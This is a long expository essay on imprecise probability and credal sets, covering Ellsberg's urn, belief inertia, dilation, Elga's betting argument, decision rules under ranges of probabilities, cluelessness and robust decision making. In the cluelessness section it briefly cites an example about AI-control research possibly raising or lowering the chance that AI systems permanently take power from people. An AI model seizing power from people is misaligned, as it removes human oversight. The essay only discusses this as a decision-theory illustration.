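In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if the next ball drawn is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black means giving black a probability below 1/3. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, so preferring it to "red or yellow" means giving yellow a probability below 1/3, which puts black above 1/3. With a credal set in which black ranges from 0 to 2/3, the pattern is easier to understand: both times, people pick the bet whose chance they know. (The set alone doesn't oblige them to, because some of its members favour the other bet each time. That takes a further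 rule for choosing.)

This is evidence about how people choose, and Savage would have told them to reconsider. The philosopher James Joyce argues that they *should* use ranges of probabilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, presents his argument with three urns, each holding a hundred marbles. The first has fifty black marbles and fifty white. The second has black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. Nobody has told you anything about the colours in the third. For each urn, how confident should you be that a marble drawn at random will be black?

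For the first urn the answer is 50%. The principle of indifference also gives 50% for the second. For the third, it gives 50% if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", or one in eleven if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. Joyce thinks that finding the right list of colours wouldn't help, because any exact number for the second or third urn would amount to acting on evidence you don't have. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, rejects this conclusion but acknowledges its appeal, since some evidence seems too unspecific to support an exact degree of belief.

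For Joyce, an unknown chance calls for a range only when the evidence doesn't single out a number. For example, a bag might contain biased coins in which every coin that favours heads has a partner that favours tails equally. If you draw one without looking, its chance of heads could be anything, but the pairing makes 50% exactly the right probability that it will land heads.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton gives the example of asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and being told 0.50496847. Most people would find this answer silly, because nothing the friend knows could support the later digits. Clifton thinks that anyone who agrees has already accepted some imprecision, and that the remaining question is how much there should be in each case.

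A reader commented below the essay that 0.5 and 0.50496847 are equally exact numbers and almost equally accurate. The longer one sounds silly because so many digits suggest that the person giving it has a great deal of evidence and would hardly change her mind. I think the reader is right about rain. Someone who rounds to 50% can still use 50% in every calculation, and the third decimal place is unlikely to affect whether they take an umbrella. Clifton's example therefore shows that people don't have exact credences, which most Bayesians would grant. It doesn't show that people need a set of probabilities to make decisions.

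*Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (Schoenfield 2012) gives a harder case. A detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 say it was Smith, and the gun was Smith's, but he has an alibi. Jones left footprints at the scene and failed a lie-detector test that is right 71% of the time, but he has no criminal record and Smith does. The detective has no idea which of them did it. Then she learns that she miscounted, and 69 witnesses named Smith.

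If the detective's credence in Smith's guilt had been exactly 50%, the extra witness should push it above 50%, and she should now think Smith the more likely culprit. Schoenfield thinks it's reasonable for her to remain as undecided as before. A credal set allows this. If her range for Smith was 30% to 70%, every probability in it rises slightly, but some are still below 50%. A Bayesian who insists on one number can answer that the detective hasn't worked out her credence, and that the uncertainty in her arithmetic is much larger than the effect of one witness. That describes her situation about as well as Schoenfield's account does, but she still doesn't know what her number is.

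### Ranges that never narrow

Rinard objects to using the widest range, 0 to 100%, when you have no evidence at all, although that seems to follow if a lack of evidence calls for a range. Suppose you know that one urn contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the marbles in another. You should obviously be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if your range for the second includes 100%, it includes the same probability you give the first, so you aren't definitely more confident about the first. Leaving out 100% doesn't help. If the first urn instead had one white marble among a million, your probability of drawing green from it would be 99.9999%, and the range for the second would still contain higher numbers.

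Rinard's second objection is that someone with this range can't learn. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and your range for "all green" is 0 to 100%. Each green marble you draw and put back multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. After ten in a row, the odds have gone up ten-billion-fold, but a probability that started at one in a trillion has only reached about 1%. Because the range also includes probabilities that started even lower, it remains 0 to 100% however many green marbles you draw (she imagines four billion).

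The licensing authority would have the same problem. If its range for "flawed" were 0 to 100%, its range for an accident would start at 0.1% to 5% and still be the same after ten thousand deployments. If it started with 1% to 99% instead, its range for an accident would be 0.1% to 4.8% after thirty clean deployments. After 300, even the highest probability in its range for "flawed" would be less than 0.01%, and the whole range for an accident would be close to 0.1%.

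*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that Walley proved completely empty prior beliefs stay empty whatever the data, and offered *near-ignorance* as a substitute. The imprecise beta model is an example. Its starting probability for an accident in the next deployment ranges from 0 to 100%, but its prior beliefs aren't completely empty, because each of its priors carries the weight of only *s* imaginary deployments, so thirty real ones outweigh it.

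However, observations also fail to narrow the range from a near-ignorant set if they meet a condition given in the 2007 paper, and a small chance of error in them is enough to meet it. Some priors in the beta model put almost all their probability on nearly every deployment ending in an accident. One deployment that was definitely clean refutes that belief. But if each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, thirty clean reports could be thirty mistakes, and a prior that was extreme enough at the start will still give more probability to that explanation. The range for the next deployment therefore stays at 0 to 100%. Few accident records are completely free of error, so the authority would be wise to exclude some extreme priors at the start, as it did with 1% and 99%.

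Vallinder explains the drawback of excluding them. On Joyce's view, your set should contain every credence function compatible with your evidence. Someone just starting to learn about the world has hardly any evidence, so almost every credence function is compatible with it. The failure to learn then affects nearly all her beliefs from the beginning, not just those about odd urns. Joyce accepts this failure in some cases, but Vallinder doubts that anyone could accept it everywhere. Avoiding it requires letting people exclude priors partly by their own judgment. But then they could also have used judgment to choose a single prior, which removes most of Joyce's objection to single priors.

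This seems right to me, though ranges can still be useful. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that rational credences should be coherent, allow learning from evidence and be unaffected by irrelevant changes in how someone presents a problem. He thinks ordinary probabilities meet these requirements acceptably and some kinds of imprecise probability meet them better. His claim applies to well-chosen sets of probabilities, and the beta model gives it some support because the model's results don't depend on how people group the outcomes.

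### Learning that widens a range

Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities in a credal set, which is called *dilation*. Suppose you have a fair coin and a mystery coin whose chance of heads you put anywhere between 10% and 90%. Somebody tosses both out of sight and tells you only that they landed the same way up. Your probability that the fair coin landed heads then goes from exactly 50% to anywhere between 10% and 90%.

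Before hearing that the coins landed the same way, you gave the fair coin a 50% chance of heads. A member of your set that gave the mystery coin a 10% chance of heads gave "both heads" 5% and "both tails" 45%, so its new probability for heads on the fair coin is 10%. For the member at 90%, it is 90%. Your range for the fair coin has gone from exactly 50% to between 10% and 90%. Hearing that the coins landed *differently* would have had the same effect, so you could have predicted before asking that either answer would widen your range.

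Schoenfield uses a case of this kind to argue *for* exact credences. A guard tosses a fair coin to decide which of two cells Smith and Jones each go in, and the detective doesn't know how it landed. A new witness looks into the cells and says that the man in Cell 1 did it. The detective should now think the man in Cell 1 is more likely to be guilty than the man in Cell 2. But tomorrow she will learn who is in which cell. The witness's statement will then be one more piece of evidence against Smith or against Jones, and she will again have no idea which of them did it. She knows this today, so it is hard to see why she shouldn't adopt tomorrow's better-informed opinion now. Schoenfield's solution is that evidence always supports an exact credence, but what people ought to believe depends partly on their abilities, so a vague attitude can be right for people whose abilities are limited.

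A defender of ranges can point out that each probability in the set is updated correctly. Anyone who gave the mystery coin a 90% chance of heads would be right to move to 90% for the fair one on hearing that they matched. That news ties the fair coin, whose chance of heads you knew, to the mystery coin, whose chance you didn't. A Bayesian with a single credence avoids the change only if she gave the mystery coin exactly 50%, and the two sides disagree about whether she was entitled to do that. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that imprecise probability is only one part of a much broader class of theories that allow rational people to become less opinionated as they learn.

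These replies explain dilation well enough, but it can still lead to odd behaviour. Suppose someone judges bets by their lower probabilities. A ticket that pays 100 if the fair coin shows heads is worth 50 to her before the news and 10 after it, so she might pay to avoid hearing a true and relevant fact.

### Arbitrary end points

Replacing an arbitrary 40% with a range of 30% to 50% seems to replace one arbitrary number with two. Rinard compares credences to colours. Some shades are definitely red and others are borderline, but there is no first borderline shade. Similarly, she thinks, there is no lowest number that might be your credence in drawing green from the mystery urn. Blurring the edges of the range, as some philosophers suggest, only moves the problem, because the blurred region would itself need an exact starting point.

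Rinard proposes making a weaker claim with the range. "Between 0.001% and 99.999%" could mean only that every number outside the range is definitely wrong, with no commitment about the numbers inside. Several ranges can then be correct at once, some more informative than others. This removes the false precision, and engineers could easily work with it. No range would completely describe anyone's beliefs, but Rinard suspects that no formal method can do better.

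For the authority, an arbitrary end point matters only when it is close to the break-even probability. If one official says 4% to 9% and another says 5% to 12%, both will require the safeguard, and they needn't agree on the end points. This is also true of single numbers, but a range also shows when the decision depends on the part the evidence doesn't determine, though a careful sensitivity analysis would show that too.

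Ranges also make forecasters harder to judge. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to argue that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, the kind that rewards honest reports. An engineer who answers every question with "0 to 100%" will never be wrong, while one who answers "1% to 3%" might be. A score can correct for this by rewarding narrow ranges, but it must then fix how much narrowness counts, and any choice will give some honest forecasters a reason to report a range other than the one they believe.

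### When the possibilities themselves are unclear

The credal sets so far have covered a known list of possibilities, and unawareness concerns the ones missing from that list. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision without more evidence or reflection. They describe a conservationist in 1920s Australia deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus but not whether it will eat native plants. The moth did clear the cactus, but other introductions of this sort went badly. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose water over coal were unaware of one of the best reasons to do so, its effect on the climate.

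Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn when to expect such gaps. A person can predict that she will become aware of something new, though not what it will be, and they argue that a modest extension of Bayesian theory can represent this. For example, an authority that licenses a new type of plant could keep a larger reserve than its list of known faults seems to justify.

This becomes much harder when someone wants to count all the effects of an action, on everyone and for all time. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of *cluelessness* about such effects. Helping a stranger across the road changes the timing of many later events and might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping could do so just as easily. Greaves thought we could treat these effects as balanced. In other cases we have definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no idea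 how to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for instance, may change the size of a population, which may have large effects of both kinds. She called this *complex* cluelessness, and she did not think we could assume that the effects balance in such cases.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, builds a general argument on unawareness. He divides it into three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, someone needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
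- If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason in either direction, and the actions aren't equal but incomparable.
- Our understanding of the total consequences of our actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni limits the conclusion to those grounds, so people may still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to prevent accidents at a plant they are responsible for.

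The second and third premises use credal sets. DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes calculating an action's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and counting one action as better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. His example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. Such research might make AI systems less likely to permanently take power from people, or it might make companies complacent and so make this more likely. He puts the change in probability anywhere from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. This range includes zero, so even before he considers how good or bad the outcomes are, he can't say that the research helps.

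He gives two reasons for keeping the ranges wide. First, the considerations people think of are a biased sample. People who like to act will notice reasons for acting, and what else they notice depends on their friends, reading and interests. Someone who discovers a new way a project could backfire should probably change her view of the ways she hasn't discovered, but nobody knows by how much. Second, dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help for long, because the categories multiply while each one remains vague.

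Greaves and William MacAskill think the ranges are narrower than this. DiGiovanni quotes their view that no reasonable credal set includes a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He answers that they underestimate how often interventions could backfire.

The width of the ranges is the weakest part of DiGiovanni's argument. He says that he made up the figures in his example, and that this is the point, since he has no reason to make them narrower. But his conclusion depends on them. If the change in probability ran from a fall of two points to a fall of a tenth of a point, the research would reduce the risk under every member of the set. Because the members have no weights, one pessimistic member is enough to prevent a comparison, however many optimistic ones there are. He also combines every probability with every value, a simplification that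 can only widen the result. And if the set has to contain everything the evidence permits, it has Vallinder's problem and may never get narrower. DiGiovanni answers that someone who finds a range arbitrary shouldn't replace it with a more arbitrary number. This is a fair reply to critics who want a single figure, but it doesn't help to decide between a wide range and a narrower one.

### The defence of best guesses

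The EA Forum collected replies to DiGiovanni during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026. One argument is that unawareness is a real difficulty but should not stop anyone from acting on a best guess about the far future.

Its first point is that unawareness affects everybody. Someone eating lunch can't list every way it might harm her, or calculate a limit on the harms she has failed to imagine, yet she is right to eat. DiGiovanni replies that the problem begins only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the details. We understand digestion fairly well and have a long record of lunches, whereas people trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered things that made good plans look bad. I find this difference convincing, but it is one of degree, so unawareness alone can't establish cluelessness. The argument has to rest on how severe the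 unawareness is in a given case.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* makes a related point using chess. A beginner sees that a bishop can win a pawn, and a stronger player sees that the move is a blunder. There may always be a further consideration that reverses the verdict. Chess engines deal with this by estimating how much they are likely to have missed, and when that is small enough they stop searching and play the best move found. The comparison works for decisions where people can measure how often deeper analysis overturns a verdict. An engine's designers can measure this over millions of games with known results, but nobody has seen the final result of even one attempt to improve the far future.

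The defenders also say that a person can have good reasons before she can state them. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true years before anyone proves it, and people drew sensible conclusions from evidence long before Bayes' rule. A best guess about the far future might also rest on reasons that nobody has yet stated. This is the weakest part of the defence. Mathematicians' hunches deserve trust because proofs and counterexamples have corrected so many earlier ones. Our hunches about total consequences have had no comparable correction, and DiGiovanni points out that we have no direct evidence that they are better than chance.

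Another argument is that forecasting gets gradually harder from dice to elections to the distant future, with no point at which it becomes impossible. Superforecasters also lack a complete list of possibilities, and they still do better than chance. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line just beyond elections, but skill that declines gradually can still become too small to matter. The forecasts in the geopolitical tournaments typically looked only a few months ahead, so they provide little evidence about skill at forecasting a century ahead. A Bayesian with a single credence could reply that if she has an advantage of 50.1% to 49.9%, it is enough to prefer one action. DiGiovanni would ask why she thinks she has that advantage, when the reverse numbers would be just as easy to defend.

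Finally, the unknown effects might cancel in expectation. Two hidden piles of objects almost certainly don't weigh exactly the same, but if you know nothing about them, you have no reason to expect the left one to be heavier, so your best estimate of the difference is zero. Any small piece of relevant evidence can then move your estimate away from zero, as the sixty-ninth witness would move a detective who began at exactly 50%.

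DiGiovanni objects that the symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers a new consideration. That isn't enough by itself, since a 50% credence in heads can be sensible even though it changes when you learn that the coin is bent. His better point is that we already know things that break the symmetry. We can swap "left" and "right" for the piles without changing anything we know, but swapping "helps" and "harms" for a real project would change a great deal, because we know some of its good and bad effects and something about why we noticed those and missed others. Anyone who still says that the unknown effects cancel out is using the principle of indifference, and has to explain why those of *this* project are as likely to be good as bad.

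## Choosing an action from a range of probabilities

After thirty clean deployments, the wider of the authority's two ranges for the chance of an accident is 0 to 6.25%. Using the safeguard has an expected loss of 2 at every probability in that range, while leaving it out has an expected loss between 0 and 6.25, depending on the probability. Minimising expected loss therefore doesn't determine whether to use the safeguard, and the authority needs an additional rule.

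Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an action from a range of probabilities. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the best-known ones on a numerical example. The rules differ only when the range contains more than one distribution. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that three of the main rules reduce to ordinary expected utility when there is only one.

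### What each rule recommends

Some rules only eliminate options. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, permits an option if it is at least as good as every alternative under at least one distribution in the set. Leaving the safeguard out is best if the chance of an accident is 1%, and fitting it is best at 5%, so the authority may do either. *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, permits an option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the set. Neither option is better than the other across the whole range, so this rule also permits both.

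Other rules usually give a single option. Under the *worst-case rule*, the best option is the one whose highest expected loss is lowest. Theorists call this rule Γ-maximin because they usually work with gains and maximise the minimum. Here the highest expected loss is 2 with the safeguard and 6.25 without it, so the rule favours the safeguard. The *best-case rule* uses the lowest expected losses instead, which are 2 with the safeguard and 0 without it, so it favours leaving the safeguard out.

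The *Hurwicz rule* scores an action as *w* times its worst expected loss plus (1 − *w*) times its best. Going without the safeguard scores 6.25*w*, which is more than 2 when *w* is above 0.32.

The *regret rule* is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. If the chance of an accident is really 0, using the safeguard has a regret of 2. If the chance is 6.25%, leaving it out has an expected loss of 6.25 instead of 2, a regret of 4.25. The safeguard has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the right choice under this rule.

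| Rule | With the safeguard | Without it | Decision | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Best above 2% | Best below 2% | Either | An option is defensible if some reasonable probability favours it |
| Maximality | Better at some probabilities | Better at some probabilities | Either | Reject only what is worse on every reasonable view |
| Worst case | 2 | 6.25 | Safeguard | Pessimism |
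| Best case | 2 | 0 | No safeguard | Optimism |
| Hurwicz | 2 | 6.25*w* | Safeguard if *w* is above 0.32 | A chosen degree of pessimism |
| Regret | 2 | 4.25 | Safeguard | Dislike of large avoidable mistakes |

Nothing in the accident record determines *w*. One official with a *w* of 0.3 and another with 0.4 would reach opposite decisions, as the two officials did when they disagreed about the prior. The regret rule doesn't use *w*, but it is sensitive to the range. With only two options like these, it is equivalent to acting on the midpoint of the range, which is 3.1% here. If the authority had used the narrower range of 0 to 3.2%, the midpoint would be 1.6%, and the regret rule would leave the safeguard out, while the worst-case rule would still require it.

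So the choice of rule can determine the decision as easily as the choice of prior can. Stating the rule separately lets the officials see whether they disagree about how dangerous the design is or about how cautious to be.

### When there are more than two options

E-admissibility and maximality can permit different actions once the authority has a third option. Suppose a cheaper device costs 1.2 and stops half of accidents, so its expected loss is 1.2 + 50p. It beats having no safeguard if p is above 2.4%, and it beats the full safeguard if p is below 1.6%. Maximality permits the device because neither alternative beats it at every probability in the range. But at each probability one of the two alternatives does better, so E-admissibility rejects it.

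E-admissibility rules out this device, which seems right. If an authority tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fit the full safeguard, its expected loss would be 1 + 50p, which is 0.2 less than the device's for every p. This comparison shows that the device is overpriced, even though nobody would license a plant by tossing a coin.

The worst-case rule can also lead to choosing an option that is not the best at any probability in the range. Suppose either the pump or the valve will fail, the chance that it is the pump is between 10% and 90%, and the authority has one free guard to put on either. The loss is 10 if the unguarded part fails and 0 otherwise. Guarding either part has a worst expected loss of 9, while shutting the plant down has a loss of 6, so an authority following the worst-case rule shuts it down. But at every probability in the range, one of the two guards has an expected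 loss of 5 or less. Levi would rule out the shutdown for that reason. A defender of the worst-case rule would reply that the authority doesn't know which guard that is. This is a fair point if the authority has to choose now.

A different weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. If the full safeguard cost 4, its greatest regret would be 4, against 2.25 for going without, so the rule would reject it. Suppose an insurer then offered a policy that costs 7 and pays 200 after an accident. The policy's greatest regret would be 7, so the rule would reject it too. But at an accident probability of 6.25%, the policy would have an expected loss of only 0.75, which would raise the greatest regret of going without protection to 5.5. The rule would then choose the safeguard, although neither its price nor the danger had changed.

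A looser test, *interval dominance*, rejects an option only if its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest. Chandler shows in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this test is too weak. Leaving the safeguard out has an expected loss between 0 and 6.25, and also paying a pointless fee of 1 raises that range to between 1 and 7.25. Because the two ranges overlap, interval dominance permits paying the fee, even though doing so is worse by exactly 1 in every case.

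In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley accepts that permissive rules often leave several options permissible. He argues that under severe uncertainty, such as uncertainty about regional climate, rationality may do no more than rule out some options, and that optimising on weak evidence does not guarantee success. He may be right about rationality, but the authority still has to issue a licence. It could eliminate options with E-admissibility and then compare the worst cases of those that remain, which would lead it to choose the safeguard. It could also prefer whichever decision is easier to reverse.

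### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that permissive rules permit too much. In his main example, you put the probability of some claim H, such as rain tomorrow, anywhere between 10% and 80%. Somebody offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about the money, and you will learn nothing about H in between. If you take both bets, you are certain to gain $5.

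Someone with an exact probability would take Bet A if that probability was below 60% and Bet B if it was above 40%, so she would always take at least one. With your range, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for Bet A and between −$7.50 and $10 for Bet B. Under both E-admissibility and maximality, each bet is optional when judged on its own, so you could refuse the first, then the second, and end up with nothing. Elga considers this plainly irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities.

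Levi accepted that his rule could permit you to refuse both bets, because he did not think you had to use the same distribution for two separate choices. Most defenders of ranges have instead looked for a way to rule out refusing both. One simple way is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you, and Elga objects that evidence too vague to determine a probability should not determine an exact price either. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows your range to 60% to 80%, after which you would accept Bet B. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence for H, just as putting on a raincoat gives you no evidence of rain.

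Choosing among whole plans is more promising. You have four plans, and "refuse both" leaves you $5 worse off than "accept both" whether or not H is true. Maximality applied to whole plans therefore rules out "refuse both", so if you refuse Bet A, you have to follow through by accepting Bet B. A similar proposal restricts sequences of choices, so that you may refuse either bet but not both.

Elga makes the same objection to both. Suppose Sally, who cares only about money, refuses Bet A and then considers Bet B. On another occasion she is offered Bet B alone. Her possible gains and losses from Bet B and her beliefs about H are the same on both occasions. He sees no reason why she should be free to refuse it in one case and not in the other.

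This objection is stronger against Sally than against a public authority. An authority can adopt a written policy for a whole series of licences, and operators will rely on it when they order equipment, so departing from it has drawbacks that Sally doesn't face. Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences are too strong, and that someone with a range can make a reasonable series of choices without them.

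If you look ahead, the worst-case rule leads you to accept Bet A without any special principle about plans. Suppose you accept Bet A. When Bet B arrives, accepting it guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with a worst expected result of −$5, so you will accept. If you refuse Bet A, accepting Bet B has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so you will refuse it too. Your first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept Bet A. Chandler proves that if you follow the worst-case rule, you will take at least one of the bets whatever your range of probabilities, as long as you remember what you did and know that your beliefs and your rule will stay the same.

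The permissive rules still let you refuse both bets even if you look ahead. Suppose you think you are equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B. Under the member of your set that gives H a probability of 80%, accepting Bet A is worth $0 on average and refusing it is worth $5, so you may refuse. A minute later, you may refuse Bet B because another member gives H a probability of 10%.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not defeat the worst-case rule. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks he conceded too much. She compares someone with a vague belief to someone who glances at a large jar and has to say whether it holds at least 150 sweets. That person answers on a whim and could easily have given the other answer. If people with ranges of probabilities bet in this unstable way, they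 can't predict what they will do about Bet B, so the reasoning that saved the worst-case rule doesn't apply to them. Mahtani allows that the plan and sequence proposals may survive this problem, since they can require consistency within a series of linked choices and leave people free to waver elsewhere.

Her description fits most people better than a strict worst-case rule does. But an authority that has published a strict worst-case rule can predict its own later decisions well enough. Elga's bets seem to show that someone with a range of probabilities should judge linked decisions together, but they don't show that this person must find an exact probability.

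### The cost of worst-case rules

Under the worst-case rule, a single member of the set can determine the decision. If the authority keeps the three engineers' answers of 0.1%, 1% and 10% as its set, it will pay up to 10 for the safeguard. Ninety more answers of 0.1% would not change that figure, but one answer of 40% would raise it to 40. The authority therefore has to exclude badly founded answers before it applies the rule, because the rule does not weight answers by how well founded they are.

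The rule can also lead people to refuse free information, as in the earlier example of the fair coin and the mystery coin. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the fair coin lands heads. Before the buyer hears whether the coins matched, the ticket's expected gain is $10. Afterwards, its worst expected result is −$30, so she would then turn it down. She would therefore pay up to $10 not to be told. Elga mentions this kind of case in his errata as a drawback of the worst-case rule.

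Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020. The theory keeps the worst-case rule but changes how the buyer updates. Ordinary updating discards possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, but the infra-Bayesian buyer keeps a record of what her plan would have earned in them.

Suppose she planned to buy the ticket whatever she heard, and she hears that the coins matched. If the mystery coin has a 10% chance of heads, the cases where the coins match contribute −$15 to the expected value of buying, and the cases where they differ contribute $25. If it has a 90% chance, the matching cases contribute $25 and the differing cases −$15. The total is $10 either way. If she refused the ticket now, the matching cases would contribute nothing, and the worst total across her set of probabilities would be −$15. So she buys the ticket, as planned, and has no reason to avoid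 the news.

### Worst-case rules in learning systems

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent stores a finite list of evaluators. Each assigns a plan the value λE(f) + b, where E(f) is the plan's expected reward under one probability distribution, λ is that distribution's weight, and b is the amount carried over from possibilities that observation has ruled out. The agent chooses the plan with the highest minimum value across the list. With only one evaluator, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

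The most informative test used two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% lever also had a small chance (about 1%, judging by the reported losses) of losing 1,000, a risk that was absent in "safe" worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever was the 70% one, but none for whether the world was risky. In the table, *regret* is how much less expected reward an agent got than the best policy for that world would have.

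| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it typically gave up about 39 in reward to avoid catastrophes. Catastrophes reduced the Bayesian's reward by only about 15 per run on average, assuming no run had more than one. The infra-Bayesian agent also had little chance to discover that it was in a safe world, because it avoided the lever that could have shown this.

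The comparison favors the worst-case rule in one respect, because the Bayesian agent does badly only if its prior is both very confident and wrong. Once an agent knows which lever has the better payoff, pulling it gains 0.4 per turn in a safe world and loses about 9.6 in a risky one, so the break-even probability of a risky world is about 4%. A Bayesian who started at 50% would also have been cautious. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about another of their tests, where a uniform prior would have led to the same choice as the worst-case rule. Their agent handles only small problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next.

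*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) applies a worst-case rule to neural networks. For each new case, the method looks for similar examples in the training data and builds a credal set around the frequencies it finds. The set narrows as the number of similar examples grows, much as the beta model's range narrows with more deployments.

The method then minimises the worst case of a *tail loss*, the average of the worst few per cent of losses, instead of the worst case of the ordinary average. The credal set protects against getting the probabilities wrong, while the tail loss gives extra weight to severe outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

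The researchers tested the method on tissue images that they had degraded by varying amounts. Its tail losses were no higher than those of the competing methods at any level of degradation. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clear images and lower on badly degraded ones.

A simulated driving task shows more clearly what the credal set contributes. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, or roughly 10% per square. The longer route is safe. The agent has to plan from a fixed record with only a few observations of the hazardous squares. Ten observations of a square with a 10% crash rate would include no crash about a third of the time, and an agent that trusts the observed frequency would then estimate the risk as zero. Löhr and colleagues compared two versions of the agent that minimised the same tail loss. The version with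 a single estimate took the short route when its records contained few observations, whereas the version with a credal set never crashed.

The licensing authority would make the same mistake if it concluded from thirty clean deployments that the accident rate was zero. However, it would also have avoided that mistake by using any of its priors from the earlier sections, and the driving comparison doesn't include a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior. The short route was also better on average, so the perfect safety record meant a worse average result, which the researchers had decided in advance was worth accepting.

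### Robust decision making

All these rules start from a fixed list of options, and a better option is often worth more than a better rule. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, at the American research institute RAND, developed a procedure called *robust decision making* that uses simulations to improve the list. They intended it for *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model. It has four main steps:

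1. The parties agree on what would count as failure, which plans to test and which uncertain factors matter, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors, without first saying how likely each combination is.
3. They search the results for the simplest description of the conditions under which a plan fails.
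4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding *triggers*, which are measurements that will set off a change of plan, and then test it again.

The parties consider probabilities last, if at all. Once they know that a plan fails only under certain conditions, they can ask how likely those conditions must be to justify paying for a more robust plan. This is the break-even question again, applied to conditions that people can recognise and discuss.

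In the licensing example, simulations might show that most accidents without the safeguard happen when the coolant leaks slowly for several weeks. The authority could then require a leak sensor that costs 0.5 and a shutdown whenever it goes off. If this stops three-quarters of accidents and false alarms cost nothing, the expected loss is 0.5 + 25p, or between 0.5 and 2.06 across the range. The sensor plan's greatest regret is 0.5, a quarter of the full safeguard's. A strict worst-case rule would still choose the safeguard, because it considers only the top of the range, where the safeguard's expected loss of 2 is slightly less than the sensor plan's 2.06.

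Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves reported a real application in 2010. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles, and its long-term plan relied on recycling waste water and storing more groundwater. In simulations, the plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply while climate change reduced imported water more than expected and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Letting the agency update its plan as conditions changed removed 72% of the high-cost results. A version that also sped up recycling and groundwater storage at the start, and added efficiency measures and storm-water capture if monitoring pointed to a shortage, removed more than 80%.

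Those percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities. The analysts chose which futures to simulate, and including more dry ones would have changed the percentages. Anyone who treats 80% of the bad simulations as 80% of the risk is applying the principle of indifference by giving every simulated future the same probability. The three conditions are the more dependable result, because water managers can check each one against what they know and watch for it over the years. The study can't show that the revised plan will work better in practice, because the region will experience only one future.

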